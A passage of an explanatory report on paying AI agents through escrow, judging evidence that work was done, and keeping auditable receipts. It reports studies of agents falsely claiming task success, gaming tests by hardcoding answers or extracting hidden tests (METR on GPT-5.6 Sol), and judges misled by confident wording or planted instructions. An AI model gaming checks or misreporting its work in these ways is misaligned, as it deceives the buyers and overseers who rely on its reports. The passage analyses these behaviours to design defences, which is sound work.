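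Milestones deal with this in advance by dividing the job into parts, each with its own payment and verdict. The firm could create one escrowed job for the first 500 words and a second for the rest. The draft has no built-in way to link such jobs, but a participant in its discussion thread proposed adding one for two-phase work, such as an investment strategy in which the agent first opens a position.

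If the firm pays in two instalments of $60, a translator who stops after the first part has been paid for half a document, which may be useless to the firm. A split of $40 and $80 gives the translator more reason to finish, but also more to lose if the evaluator wrongly rejects the final part. Each extra milestone adds another evaluation and more transaction charges, so two parts are probably enough for a job this small.

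Milestones can also defeat the firm's spending controls. A $300 translation paid in three $100 milestones passes a limit of $200 per payment. The firm's software should add up all the milestones of a job before comparing the total with that limit or deciding whether to ask a person.

### When the two sides disagree

The evaluator's decision settles any disagreement about quality. If the evaluator rejects a good translation over its terminology, the same transaction returns the $120 to the firm, and the translator cannot appeal through the contract. If the evaluator accepts gibberish, the translator gets $114 and the firm cannot reverse the payment. Crapis and colleagues state that the draft includes no dispute resolution.

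Someone who wants an appeal has to build it into the evaluator. A program could publish a provisional verdict, wait two days for an objection, let a named arbitrator overrule the verdict, and then send the final decision to the escrow contract. The expiry time has to fall after the appeal ends, because otherwise the firm could claim a refund partway through.

### Bonds for the translator and the evaluator

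A refund returns the firm's $120 but doesn't compensate it for the delay. If a missed deadline costs the firm $30, the translator could deposit a $30 bond when it promises to deliver, and the firm would receive the bond if nothing arrives. The draft has no such bond, though developers could add one with a hook.

Bonds can also encourage false rejections. A firm that acts as its own evaluator could reject a good translation, recover its $120 and collect the translator's $30 bond. The bond is safe for the translator only if someone independent decides when it is forfeited. Bonds are also hard on small providers. A translator with ten jobs in progress would have $300 locked up, which could exclude honest translators who can't afford it.

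A proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would make evaluators post a bond too, which they would lose if their evaluations were consistently bad. It would also assign evaluators partly at random, so a client can't pick a friendly one. The bond deters cheating only if the evaluator expects to lose more than it would gain. For instance, if a translator offers a $60 bribe and the chance of discovery is one in three, the evaluator has to risk losing more than $180.

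### The approved payee may be the escrow contract

Escrow weakens the firm's payee list. The $120 goes to the escrow contract first, so the firm has to approve the contract as a payee. An attacker who controls the purchasing agent could then create a job with one accomplice as translator and another as evaluator, and fund it through the contract. The payment would pass the payee check, and the first accomplice would collect the money minutes later.

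To prevent this, the firm's payment software should read the job from the contract before it signs the payment. It should check that the provider is the approved translator, that the firm has chosen the evaluator and any hook, and that the price and expiry match the order. The agent shouldn't be able to fund a job in any other way.

### What the records of real agents show

For high-value jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend stakes or a reputation system such as ERC-8004, a related Ethereum standard with public registries where agents list their identities and clients rate them. If those ratings were reliable, the firm could use them to choose a translator or an evaluator, and might sometimes do without escrow.

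In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues tested this on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. They collected every identity and reputation record from the launch of ERC-8004 in late January until 13 May, covering 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. They also used transaction costs, x402 payments and the agents' description files.

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

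The ratings were no better, since at least 98.7% of them on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses, so they can't have paid for the service that way.

Fake ratings are also cheap and powerful. The registry accepts enormous positive and negative scores and computes a plain average. To move an average from *m* to a target *t* when an agent has *n* ratings, an attacker submits one more rating of:

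(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If a translator has 20 ratings that average 95, a single rating of −1,900 would bring the average down to zero. Posting a rating cost a median of 0.27 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings, and users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found no established system for making that choice.

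To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder, which was 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. The true share of coordinated reviewers could be lower, because two strangers may share a funder if they withdraw money from the same crypto exchange. Even so, a high score isn't a good enough reason for the firm to skip escrow with an unknown translator.

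The study also shows that agents can receive money directly or through escrow. In a direct payment, the client's stablecoins go to the agent's wallet in one transfer. In an escrowed payment, they go to a shared contract run under the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) from Virtuals, a company whose staff co-wrote ERC-8183. The contract marks the job as funded in a separate step, and after the evaluation it either pays the provider, minus platform and evaluator fees, or refunds the client.

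Of the 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment number, 668 led to that single escrow contract, because every ACP job on Base uses it. These ratings are only about 0.5% of those on Base, and people who attach proof of payment may be unusual, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all agent payments use escrow. A flaw in the shared contract could put the money for all unfinished jobs at risk at once.

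Shared escrow also makes payments harder to trace. The deposit carries no job number, and the address that finally receives the money is not the wallet the agent lists under ERC-8004. When it pays, the firm should record which job each deposit is for, because an outsider may be unable to match them later.

### Money entrusted to the agent needs insurance

Escrow protects the firm's payment for the work, but some jobs also require the firm to give the agent money to spend. For example, the translator might need $150 to buy a licensed glossary before it can start. The firm can hold back the $120 fee until delivery, but not the $150, because the translator has to spend it first.

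*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that handles the fee and the entrusted money separately. The fee goes into escrow. For the entrusted money, an insurer estimates the risk, charges the client a premium and may require the provider to post collateral. If a covered failure occurs, the provider loses collateral and the insurer pays the client's loss up to an agreed limit. If the client declines the insurance or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only after a person accepts the full risk.

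An example in ERC-8183 shows that holding an agent's fee in escrow doesn't protect other funds the client gives it. A client gives an agent tokens to exchange for another currency, and a hook passes the tokens to the agent at the start. If the agent never delivers, the client gets its fee back but not the tokens. If the agent delivers but the evaluator rejects the result, the hook returns the exchanged currency to the agent, which has also kept the original tokens.

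In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, the insurer calculates its premium as:

estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + markup)

If the translator disappears with the $150, the firm receives $60 from the collateral and the remaining $90 from the insurer. With a 10% chance of failure and a 20% markup, the premium is 10% × $90 × 1.2, or $10.80.

The simulation ran 5,000 transactions, in which providers failed 15% of the time on average. Simulated clients bought insurance if it seemed cheaper than their expected loss. Providers were less willing to take part when the insurer demanded more collateral. With no markup and perfect risk estimates, clients bought insurance in 44.6% of cases, and their average loss fell by 61%. With a markup of 100%, they bought it in 12.6% of cases, and the reduction shrank to 24%.

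Those percentages overstate the benefit to clients because the loss calculation leaves out the premiums they paid. Collateral demands also prevented some failures by blocking risky jobs, but they blocked jobs that would have succeeded as well.

The insurer lost 1,412 when it charged no markup, which Hua and colleagues take as proof that a markup is necessary. But by their own formulas, premiums without a markup should equal payouts on average, so this loss may be bad luck in a single run. An insurer needs a margin to survive bad luck, but one run can't show how large it should be. The result for poor risk estimates is clearer. When the insurer missed every real risk, it charged almost nothing, 82% of clients bought insurance, and it lost 67,483.

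The simulation tests insurance, not escrow for fees, and doesn't estimate how often real agents fail. Two of the paper's seven co-authors work for t54.ai, which publishes the software, and a third works on ACP at Virtuals. The main practical obstacle is that an insurer needs failure rates to set a fair price, and the ERC-8004 ratings are too unreliable to supply them.

### When escrow costs more than it saves

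With the 5% fees in the earlier example, escrow costs $6 on the $120 job. The translator pays this at first but will probably add it to the price. If a familiar translator fails to deliver 2% of the time, the firm's expected loss without escrow is $2.40, so escrow isn't worth the fee. For a new translator with a 15% risk, the expected loss is $18, so it is. A firm could use escrow for the first few jobs with each payee and switch to a cheaper method once it has its own record of that payee's good work.

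The transaction charges alone are too high for a five-cent data lookup. A job under ERC-8183 normally takes at least five transactions: creating the job, setting the price, paying in, submitting and accepting. If each cost as much as posting a rating in the ERC-8004 study, the five would come to about 1.4 cents on Base and 27.5 cents on Ethereum, before any fee for an evaluator to check the answer. Many agents also earn very little; among those on Base whose direct payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total.

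The usual alternative to escrow is to keep the amount at risk small. The agent can pay for one lookup at a time and stop after a bad answer, so it never loses more than a few cents. Xu considers prices as low as a thousandth of a dollar for one request to an AI model and suggests using payment channels or combining many payments into one.

In a payment channel, the firm locks up a deposit once, for example $20 for the month's 400 lookups. After each answer, the agent signs a message stating the total owed so far, which rises by five cents each time. These messages stay off the blockchain, and at the end of the month the seller submits only the last one to collect its money. The firm gets back whatever it hasn't spent, and the month needs only a few blockchain transactions instead of 400.

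A seller can also keep a tab and bill once a day, but it then risks not being paid for a day's lookups. If the firm instead buys a block of lookups in advance, it risks losing any unused balance.

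## Deciding what proves that the work was done

An escrow contract pays as soon as the evaluator accepts the work, so the firm could lose its $120 if the evaluator relies on weak evidence. For the translation, the evidence could be anything from a message that the work is done to the judgment of a bilingual employee who has read all 1,000 words.

Much of the evidence that software can produce concerns the process, such as proof that the translation agent received the document, called a language model and returned a file. But the firm is paying for a result, a German text with the same meaning as the English one, so a provider can prove every step and still deliver a bad translation.

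### Ten kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's statement | The provider claims to have finished | Whether the claim is true | Almost nothing | Claim success anyway |
| Log of tool calls | The steps the provider recorded | Whether the log is complete and the steps were useful | Storage, and time to read it | Invent or omit entries |
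| Matching file hash | The file is the same one the hash came from | Whether the file is any good | Almost nothing | Hash a bad file |
| Automated test | The work passes the cases in the test | Everything outside those cases | Mostly the time to write the test | Find the test and write answers to fit it |
| Repeated execution | A second run gives the same result | Mistakes that both runs share | About as much as the first run | Return the same wrong answer twice |
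| Hardware attestation | Particular code ran on a protected chip | Whether the code and its inputs suited the job | Special hardware and setup | Run poor code, or attack the chip |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A given program turned given inputs into a given output | Whether they were the right program and inputs | Usually far more computing than the job itself | Prove that a useless program ran |
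| Model acting as judge | A model rates the work as acceptable | Whether the model is right | Usually small beside a $120 job | Write to please the model, or plant instructions in the work |
| Independent evaluator | An outsider considers the work acceptable | Whether the outsider is competent and honest | A fee and a delay | Bribe the evaluator, or pick a friendly one |
| Acceptance by the principal | The firm agrees to pay | Whether anyone looked closely | An employee's time | Hide faults from a hurried reader; a dishonest firm can reject good work |

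Process evidence is enough when a program defines the right answer. If the firm orders the total of a million invoices, a proof that an agreed program added up the agreed files also proves that the total is right. A matching hash likewise proves that a purchased dataset is genuine if the publisher has listed the genuine file's hash, but this check doesn't work for a translation because nobody can list the hash of a good one in advance.

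A provider's own statement that it did the work is very weak evidence. Agents failed 1,730 of the 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks that Advani (2026) examined in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. About 6% of all runs included a false claim of this kind, and a buyer can't tell which ones. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

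In the telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents made false claims in only 3% of failures. Agents may make fewer false claims to buyers who check, but Advani had only one such set of tasks and can't rule out other explanations.

### What TessPay's proof covers

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose a payment system that keeps the money in escrow until the provider submits a "Proof of Task Execution". The proof is a bundle of process evidence:

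1. A protocol called TLSNotary produces receipts for the agent's exchanges with web servers, including its calls to a language model and to other tools.
2. A signed token contains hashes of the job's inputs and outputs and ties them to one version of the agent.
3. A protected chip can attest that the agent ran inside it.
4. A group of validators checks the bundle against a list of required items and votes on it.
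5. If the vote succeeds, the escrow contract pays.

For the $120 translation, the bundle could show that the agent received the right document, sent it to a named model and returned a file with a certain hash. If the model skipped two paragraphs, all of that would still be true, and the escrow would still pay unless the list of required items included a check for missing text.

Goenka and colleagues leave the assessment of quality to future work, and acknowledge that "lazy" or "hallucinated" output might pass the technical checks. They report no experiments and no costs. They require more evidence for larger payments. Payments under $10 need only a simple receipt, those from $10 to $1,000 need the full bundle, and larger ones need several notaries or a hardware attestation. The extra evidence makes it harder to fake the process of an expensive job, but doesn't show whether the work is good.

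The design suits jobs whose result is an event on someone else's server. In one of the paper's examples, an agent manages investments and earns its fee only if the receipts for its trades match the plan the customer approved. The customer ordered the trade itself, and a receipt from the exchange is good evidence that it happened.

The paper also presents protected hardware as a defence against prompt injection, which seems wrong. The hardware can stop an outsider from altering the agent's code, but its attestation, like a signature, would still be valid if the agent obeyed a planted instruction.

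*TessIndex*, by the same team (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026), describes a registry that tests agents before listing them. An agent performs a sample task on protected hardware, verifiers compare the receipts with the agent's stated abilities, and the agent gets "verified" status if it passes. This test is more useful than an agent's description of itself, but it shows only that the agent could do the sample task on that day. A translation agent could pass with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one. The team has not yet tested the registry against false claims of ability or corrupt verifiers.

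Process evidence does catch rule-breaking that an inspection of the result would miss. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) checked whether customer-service agents followed procedure as well as reaching a correct result. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when they counted only runs that did both, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. If the translation agent produces an excellent translation but leaks the firm's secret by pasting a description of an unannounced product into a public website, a reliable log could reveal the leak.

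### What agreement among verifiers adds

If seven validators check the TessPay bundle and all agree that it is valid, their agreement protects the firm in case one of them is faulty or has taken a bribe. Voting systems of this type generally work as long as fewer than a third of the voters misbehave. But seven votes are no better than one on the meaning of the German text, because all seven validators saw the same receipts and none of the receipts concerns that meaning.

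Goenka and colleagues propose choosing TessIndex verifiers at random and requiring deposits from them, much like the proposal for ERC-8183 evaluators. Neither measure helps with a bad translation that no verifier had to read.

Agreement among verifiers is stronger evidence if they inspect the work itself and make different mistakes. If each of three evaluators accepts 10% of bad translations and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%, but it still accepts 10% if all three overlook the same faults. The firm would gain more from varied checks, such as a program that compares the numbers in the two texts and a person who reads the German, than from three copies of one model.

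### How accurate the evaluator has to be

An evaluator can accept bad work or reject good work, and both mistakes give the translator less reason to do the job properly. The following calculation, made for this report, shows how many mistakes the firm can tolerate.

Let *P* be the price and *c* the cost of doing the work honestly. Let *a* be the chance that the evaluator accepts bad work, and *b* the chance that it rejects good work. An honest translator expects to earn (1 − *b*)*P* − *c*. A translator who sends gibberish at no cost expects *aP*. Honest work pays better when:

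(1 − *a* − *b*) × *P* > *c*

Now suppose the translator also puts up a bond *B* and loses it if the evaluator rejects the work. An honest translator loses the bond with probability *b*, and a shirker loses it with probability 1 − *a*. Honest work then pays better when:

(1 − *a* − *b*) × (*P* + *B*) > *c*

For the translation, *P* is $120. Suppose honest work costs the translator $60.

- With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.85 × $120, or $102. That is more than $60, so no bond is necessary.
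- With *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.15, it is 0.45 × $120, or $54. That is too little, so the firm needs a bond above $13.33, because 0.45 × $133.33 is $60.

If *a* and *b* add up to 1 or more, no bond is large enough, because a shirker is at least as likely to get paid as an honest translator.

The calculation assumes a single job, a translator who knows the error rates and cares only about average earnings, and no fees. It also assumes that honest work is always good and shirked work is always bad. A translator who hopes for repeat business has another reason to be honest, so a smaller bond might be enough.

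Other changes raise the required bond. With the 5% escrow fees from the earlier example, the translator receives $114, and the bond in the second case must exceed $19.33. If an honest translator produces good work only 90% of the time, the left side shrinks by a tenth, and the bond must exceed $28.15 even without fees. If shirking costs something, *c* is the amount the shirker saves, which makes cheating less attractive.

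### How often model judges are wrong

A model judge is the cheapest way to assess the quality of something like a translation. The best recent measurements of its error rates come from software repairs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested model judges on repairs that 35 coding-agent configurations had submitted for 250 real software problems. Each judge read the problem description and the proposed code change, then decided whether the repair worked. Li compared the verdicts with the software's own test results.

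In the table, *a* and *b* are Li's medians across the 35 configurations. The last column applies the formula above to a $120 repair that costs $60 to do honestly.

| Judge | Bad repairs accepted (*a*) | Good repairs rejected (*b*) | 1 − *a* − *b* | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 0.247 | $123 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 0.209 | $167 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 0.378 | $39 |

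With any of these judges, shirking would pay better than honest work unless the firm also demanded a bond. Two of the required bonds are larger than the price of the job.

Combining the judges has limited benefit. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would accept about 61% of the bad repairs, more than GPT-6 Sol would alone. Requiring all three to accept would cut that to about 17%, and a bond of just over $17 would then be enough. But this rule would also reject about 39% of good repairs, so an honest provider would earn only about $7 a job on average and might well turn the work down.

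These figures may not match the error rates for deliberate shirking. The agents in the study were trying to solve the problems, and their failed repairs may look more convincing than a lazy provider's empty file. A provider who set out to fool the judge might produce something more convincing still. The judges also couldn't run the code. Li has not yet had people review the repairs independently, so some repairs counted as bad may be good ones that failed a faulty test.

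More troubling, the judges accepted more bad work from better agents. On the same problems, they accepted failed repairs from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in a second set of eight agent configurations. If a provider upgrades its agent, the firm's check could therefore become less reliable even though the judge hasn't changed.

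For the same reason, the firm can't measure a judge's error rates once and rely on them indefinitely. When Li corrected judges' scores for a new version of an agent using their error rates on the old version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Some of the mistakes LLM judges make are predictable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorted the errors judges made when assessing tasks that agents carried out on phones. The judges accepted failures because a screen looked right, because the agent had done part of the task, or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest" or a specific date. They rejected successes when the final screen didn't show the change. A translation judge could likewise overlook a missing paragraph, so the firm should have it check each requirement in the spend intent separately.

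Confident language can also mislead judges. In Advani's tests, they gave higher marks to agents that claimed success, whether or not the agents had succeeded. Advani measured how well each judge separated false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the five judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Most were older models, and newer ones may do better.

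Li found no such effect with code, where judges who also read the agent's closing message didn't accept more bad repairs. This may be because a coding judge can read the repair itself, whereas the customer-service judges had only a transcript and couldn't check the database for a refund. The firm should give its judge the original and the finished translation, but not the translator's account of the job.

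A much simpler program, which looked for word patterns typical of false claims, did better than Advani's judges. It caught 72% of the false claims by flagging a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, so it can help a person decide what to inspect but shouldn't decide payments. Rewording a message to sound more confident changed the program's answer, and the judges', in about 20% to 25% of cases.

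A judge is useful only if something acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent that their company runs. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the automatic quality gate passed all 100. In a larger sample, the judge noted a possible fault in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The study covered one product and a small sample, but the mistake would be easy to repeat with escrow. Before relying on a judge, the firm should submit a deliberately bad file and check that the payment stops.

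### When the agent games the test

Fatigue and confident language don't affect automated tests. But if passing a test releases the money, an agent can get paid by passing it without doing the work.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

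The cheating made the results almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A buyer who pays whenever the tests pass is in effect counting cheating as success.

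METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found that all three commercial coding agents it studied sometimes gamed tests, even on problems with clear instructions. One common method is to write the expected answers into the program, so that it works only on the test cases.

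Hidden tests catch much of the faulty work that passes visible ones. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with a set of visible tests, then ran a second set that the agents hadn't seen. The agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on the two sets grew with task complexity and was wider for weaker models. A buyer who runs only the visible tests is therefore most likely to overpay for complex work from a weak agent.

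### Evidence for three purchases

For a five-cent data query, the agent pays first, and the evidence is used to decide whether it buys again. The firm should require a signed answer that includes the time and a hash of the question, so the provider can't later deny having sent it. The firm's software should check that the answer has the right format and a plausible value.

None of that shows that the data is true, so the firm should also check a random sample against a second source. Checking 20 of the month's 400 queries at five cents each costs $1. If the second source exposes every invented answer in the sample, a provider who invents 10% of its answers has about an 88% chance of getting caught. The provider mustn't be able to predict which queries the firm will check.

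For the $120 translation, a program should first check that the file opens, the text is in German, no section is missing, and names and numbers match the original. A model judge can then compare the translation with the original paragraph by paragraph and mark doubtful passages. Before the money is released from escrow, a person who reads both languages should check the marked passages and a few random others. For the first few jobs with a new translator, that person should be independent of both sides and read the whole text.

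None of the studies above measured errors in judging translations, so the firm should test its own procedure. It could insert 20 translations with known faults, such as a missing sentence, a changed number or a reversed meaning, among those the evaluator checks. If the evaluator accepts two of them, *a* is probably between 3% and 30%. Even if *a* is 30%, with *b* at 5%, the left side of the formula is $78, so honest work still pays better than shirking. The firm should repeat the test after any change to the evaluator or the translator's model.

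For a software repair, the evaluator should run the tests on a clean machine that the provider can't reach. A test that reproduces the fault should fail on the old code and pass on the new, and the software's existing tests should still pass. The evaluator should use its own copy of the tests, in case the provider has altered them, and add hidden ones. It should also limit the number of attempts and return only a pass or a fail, because detailed replies could help the provider work out what the hidden tests contain.

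A dishonest buyer could abuse hidden tests by adding impossible requirements after the work arrives. To prevent this, before the work starts, the independent evaluator can write the tests from the agreed description and give both sides a hash of the tests combined with a random value. After the verdict, the evaluator reveals the tests and the random value so the provider can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed the tests. A programmer should still read the repair before the escrow pays, looking for code written only to pass the tests and for changes unrelated to the fault.

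## Issuing portable receipts and auditing from them

A portable receipt is a signed record that an auditor can check without access to the system that issued it. Once the firm has accepted the translation and the translator has its $120, nobody can stop the payment, but an auditor may still have to explain it, perhaps two years later, when the firm uses a different purchasing agent and the translator has closed down.

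### What the receipt should contain

A simplified receipt for the translation job could look like this.

| Line | Entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The firm, company card ending 4242 | The credential provider, which manages the card |
| Agent | Hash of the purchasing agent's public key | The firm, which named that key in its mandate |
| Payee | The translation agent's ID and legal name | The payment processor, which knows whose account it credits |
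| Mandates | Hashes of May's open mandates and the two closed ones | The firm for the limits, the purchasing agent for this purchase |
| Purchase | Hash of the signed order for one translation, up to 1,000 words | The translation agent |
| Amount | 12000 US cents | The payment processor |
| Result | Paid, with the processor's payment reference | The payment processor |
| Delivery | Hash of the German file, and the verdict "accepted" | The firm for the file's arrival, the evaluator for the verdict |
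| Time (UTC) | 14 May: paid 10:02, delivered 15:10, accepted 16:40 | Each party for its own step |
| Signatures | One from each party above | Anyone with the matching public keys can check them |

No single party can vouch for every line of a receipt. If the translation agent alone signed it, the signature would be good evidence of what the agent sold but poor evidence of what the firm had authorised. The agent also knows which file it sent, but not whether the file arrived. A useful receipt is therefore a bundle of statements, each signed by the party that knows the facts it covers and linked to the others by hashes.

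Anyone who signs later should add a new statement and leave the earlier ones unchanged, because changing a signed record changes its hash and breaks every link to it. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026), a proposed audit format for agent payments, lets the payee confirm a receipt by signing a separate document that contains an exact copy of it.

Refunds need the same treatment. In *Provable Compliance*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) seal the record of a finished transaction and put any later refund, chargeback or dispute in a linked record. If the translator returns the $120 in June, the firm has an unchanged receipt from May and a second record that explains the refund.

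### AP2's two receipts

The payee's checkout receipt and the processor's payment receipt both give the issuer, the time and a status of success or error. A successful checkout receipt also has an order number. The payment receipt has a payment number and, after a success, may include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. The firm should ask for these confirmation numbers because they can help an auditor find the payment on a card statement.

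Each receipt has a `reference` field that holds the hash of a closed mandate. The hash in the payment receipt identifies the closed payment mandate, which gives the amount and payee. The hash in the checkout receipt identifies the closed checkout mandate, which contains the signed order. Neither receipt states the price or describes the translation, so an auditor who has only the payment receipt can tell that a payment succeeded, but not how much the firm paid or for what.

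The firm also has to keep each mandate exactly as the agent sent it. AP2 computes the reference using the hashing method of its selective-disclosure format, which covers both the mandate and the entries the agent revealed. A copy that reveals one more supplier from the payee list has a different hash, so it does not match the receipt.

An auditor can use the error receipts from refused payments to see what the agent tried to buy, but must leave them out when adding up spending.

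Under AP2, the purchasing agent or the payee is expected to supply the checkout documents in a dispute. The payment documents can come from the agent, the credential provider, the card network or the processor. If the agent's copies disappear, the firm can get the signed order only from the payee, here the translator, who may be its opponent in the dispute. The firm's software should copy every document on arrival to storage that the agent can't change.

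Retention, retrieval and dispute procedures are outside AP2's scope, though it suggests an automated way to look up a checkout mandate using the order's hash from the payment mandate.

### Checking a disputed purchase

AP2 requires five checks before anyone relies on the documents as evidence. For the $120 job, they run as follows:

1. Check the checkout mandate as the translator should have done at the time, including the signatures and the limits on what the agent may buy.
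2. Recompute the hash of the signed order from the order itself, to expose any later change.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt's reference matches the closed checkout mandate. This exposes a receipt from another purchase.
4. Check the payment mandate against the same order hash, so nobody can pair the payment with a different order.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt's reference matches the closed payment mandate.

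Taken literally, the five checks could all succeed for a $220 translation even though the firm's maximum is $200. For the fourth check, AP2 refers to the processor's rules, which require the payment to belong to the order but don't mention the firm's spending limits. Those limits appear in the credential provider's rules, so an auditor should run the credential provider's checks as well.

The auditor should also test each mandate's expiry against the time of the payment, not the date of the audit, or every mandate that has since expired will appear invalid. The five checks cover only one purchase, so the auditor has to add up the month's payments separately to test the budget.

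### x402's receipts for small purchases

x402 offers receipts as an optional extension. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a server with the extension signs an offer when it quotes a price, and a receipt when it answers a paid request. The offer gives the address of the service, the blockchain, the amount, the seller's wallet and an expiry time, which is five minutes later by default. The receipt gives the address of the service, the blockchain, the buyer's wallet and the time.

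An x402 receipt contains neither the amount nor a hash of the answer. The amount is in the offer, but the receipt doesn't identify which offer the agent accepted. x402's software checks that the receipt and the offer have the same service address and blockchain, that the wallet belongs to the buyer, and that the receipt is less than an hour old. If a data provider raises its price from five cents to eight within that hour, the same receipt matches both offers. The one-hour limit suits an agent that checks immediately after paying, so an auditor who checks a year later has to change that setting.

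A seller can close most of this gap by adding the blockchain transaction's hash to the receipt, which lets the auditor look up the amount. The software omits this hash by default to protect privacy. For a five-cent lookup, the firm should ask the provider to include it, and should keep its own copy of the offer and a hash of the answer.

x402 describes these receipts as proof of delivery, which is too strong. The server signs automatically whenever it reports success, even if the answer is empty or wrong. The receipt is good evidence that the provider claimed to have answered, and the firm can hold the provider to that claim.

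### What makes a receipt portable

An auditor can read a receipt years later only if its format is public. The receipt also has to include everything the auditor needs, because a number that has to be looked up in the provider's database is useless after the provider shuts down.

Software must also write the same data in the same way every time. If one program writes an amount as `120` and another writes it as `"120"`, the hashes will differ, and a genuine receipt can look altered. RFC 8785, a public specification, fixes details such as the order of fields and the form of numbers. It doesn't convert numbers to text or text to numbers, so the receipt format must also specify which to use. Dogru admits that earlier versions of Cedulon called their encoding "canonical" without defining it, which made it impossible to write an independent checker from the text.

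Keys are the hardest part to preserve. A forger can put their own public key in a fake receipt, so the auditor needs the translator's key from a source the forger doesn't control. Some x402 sellers publish their keys in a file on their website. If a seller later removes a key from the file, an auditor can no longer find it there, according to x402. The same happens if the website closes.

The firm should save a copy of a payee's public key, with the date and source, when it approves the payee and whenever the payee changes keys. Dogru requires checkers to accept several keys for one issuer, because genuine receipts signed with a retired key would otherwise look like forgeries.

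A thief who steals the translator's key two years from now can sign a receipt dated 14 May of this year, and the signature will verify. To expose the forgery, the auditor needs evidence that the real receipts existed before the theft.

### Proving that a record existed

A transparency log provides that evidence. It is a list that anyone can add to but nobody should be able to change unnoticed. The log's software hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one value, the root, is left, so changing any entry changes the root.

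To show that the $120 receipt is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of one neighbouring hash from each level. The auditor hashes the receipt, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up to the root. If the result matches the log's published root from May, the receipt existed by then.

These proofs are small because each level halves the number of values. A log with a million entries has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes:

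20 × 32 = 640 bytes

The proof also needs the entry's position, which adds a few bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries adds only one more hash.

The proof is only as reliable as the root, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show the auditor one root and everyone else another. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the roots they see, so that people can compare them. Dogru also warns against accepting a weaker substitute, a signed note in which the operator acknowledges a hash, because it doesn't show that the receipt is in the log.

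A firm with about 40 payments a month doesn't need its own log. It can put the month's mandates, orders, receipts and keys in one archive, hash the archive, and send the hash to its outside accountant on the first of the next month. If the accountant keeps the dated message, the firm can later show that it hasn't changed the archive since.

### The discontinued draft on attested payments

A signature identifies a key but not the program that used it. Hawkins (2026) tried to record both in the draft *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*. The draft ties the firm's permission to spend to a hash of one approved program and to a key that protected hardware creates and never releases. The firm registers that permission in a transparency log before the agent spends anything. An auditor can then confirm that the $200 limit existed before the purchase and wasn't added later to win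 a dispute.

The draft also requires whoever carries out the payments to keep a list of the payments it has counted against the budget. Each entry is a hash of the amount, payee, time and permission. If the translator knows those details for its own $120 payment, it can compute the same hash and look for it in the list.

One developer tried the first version of the draft by registering a permission in a public log. The attempt exposed three ways identical permissions could produce different hashes or confuse different programs. Hawkins notes that these problems were found by building something, not by reading the text.

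The draft never became a standard. Hawkins submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards and lets anyone post a draft. The second version appeared on 15 August 2026, and Hawkins (2026) withdrew it twelve days later in *Notice of Discontinuation*. Hawkins runs payment services on similar hardware, but they predate the draft and don't follow it as written.

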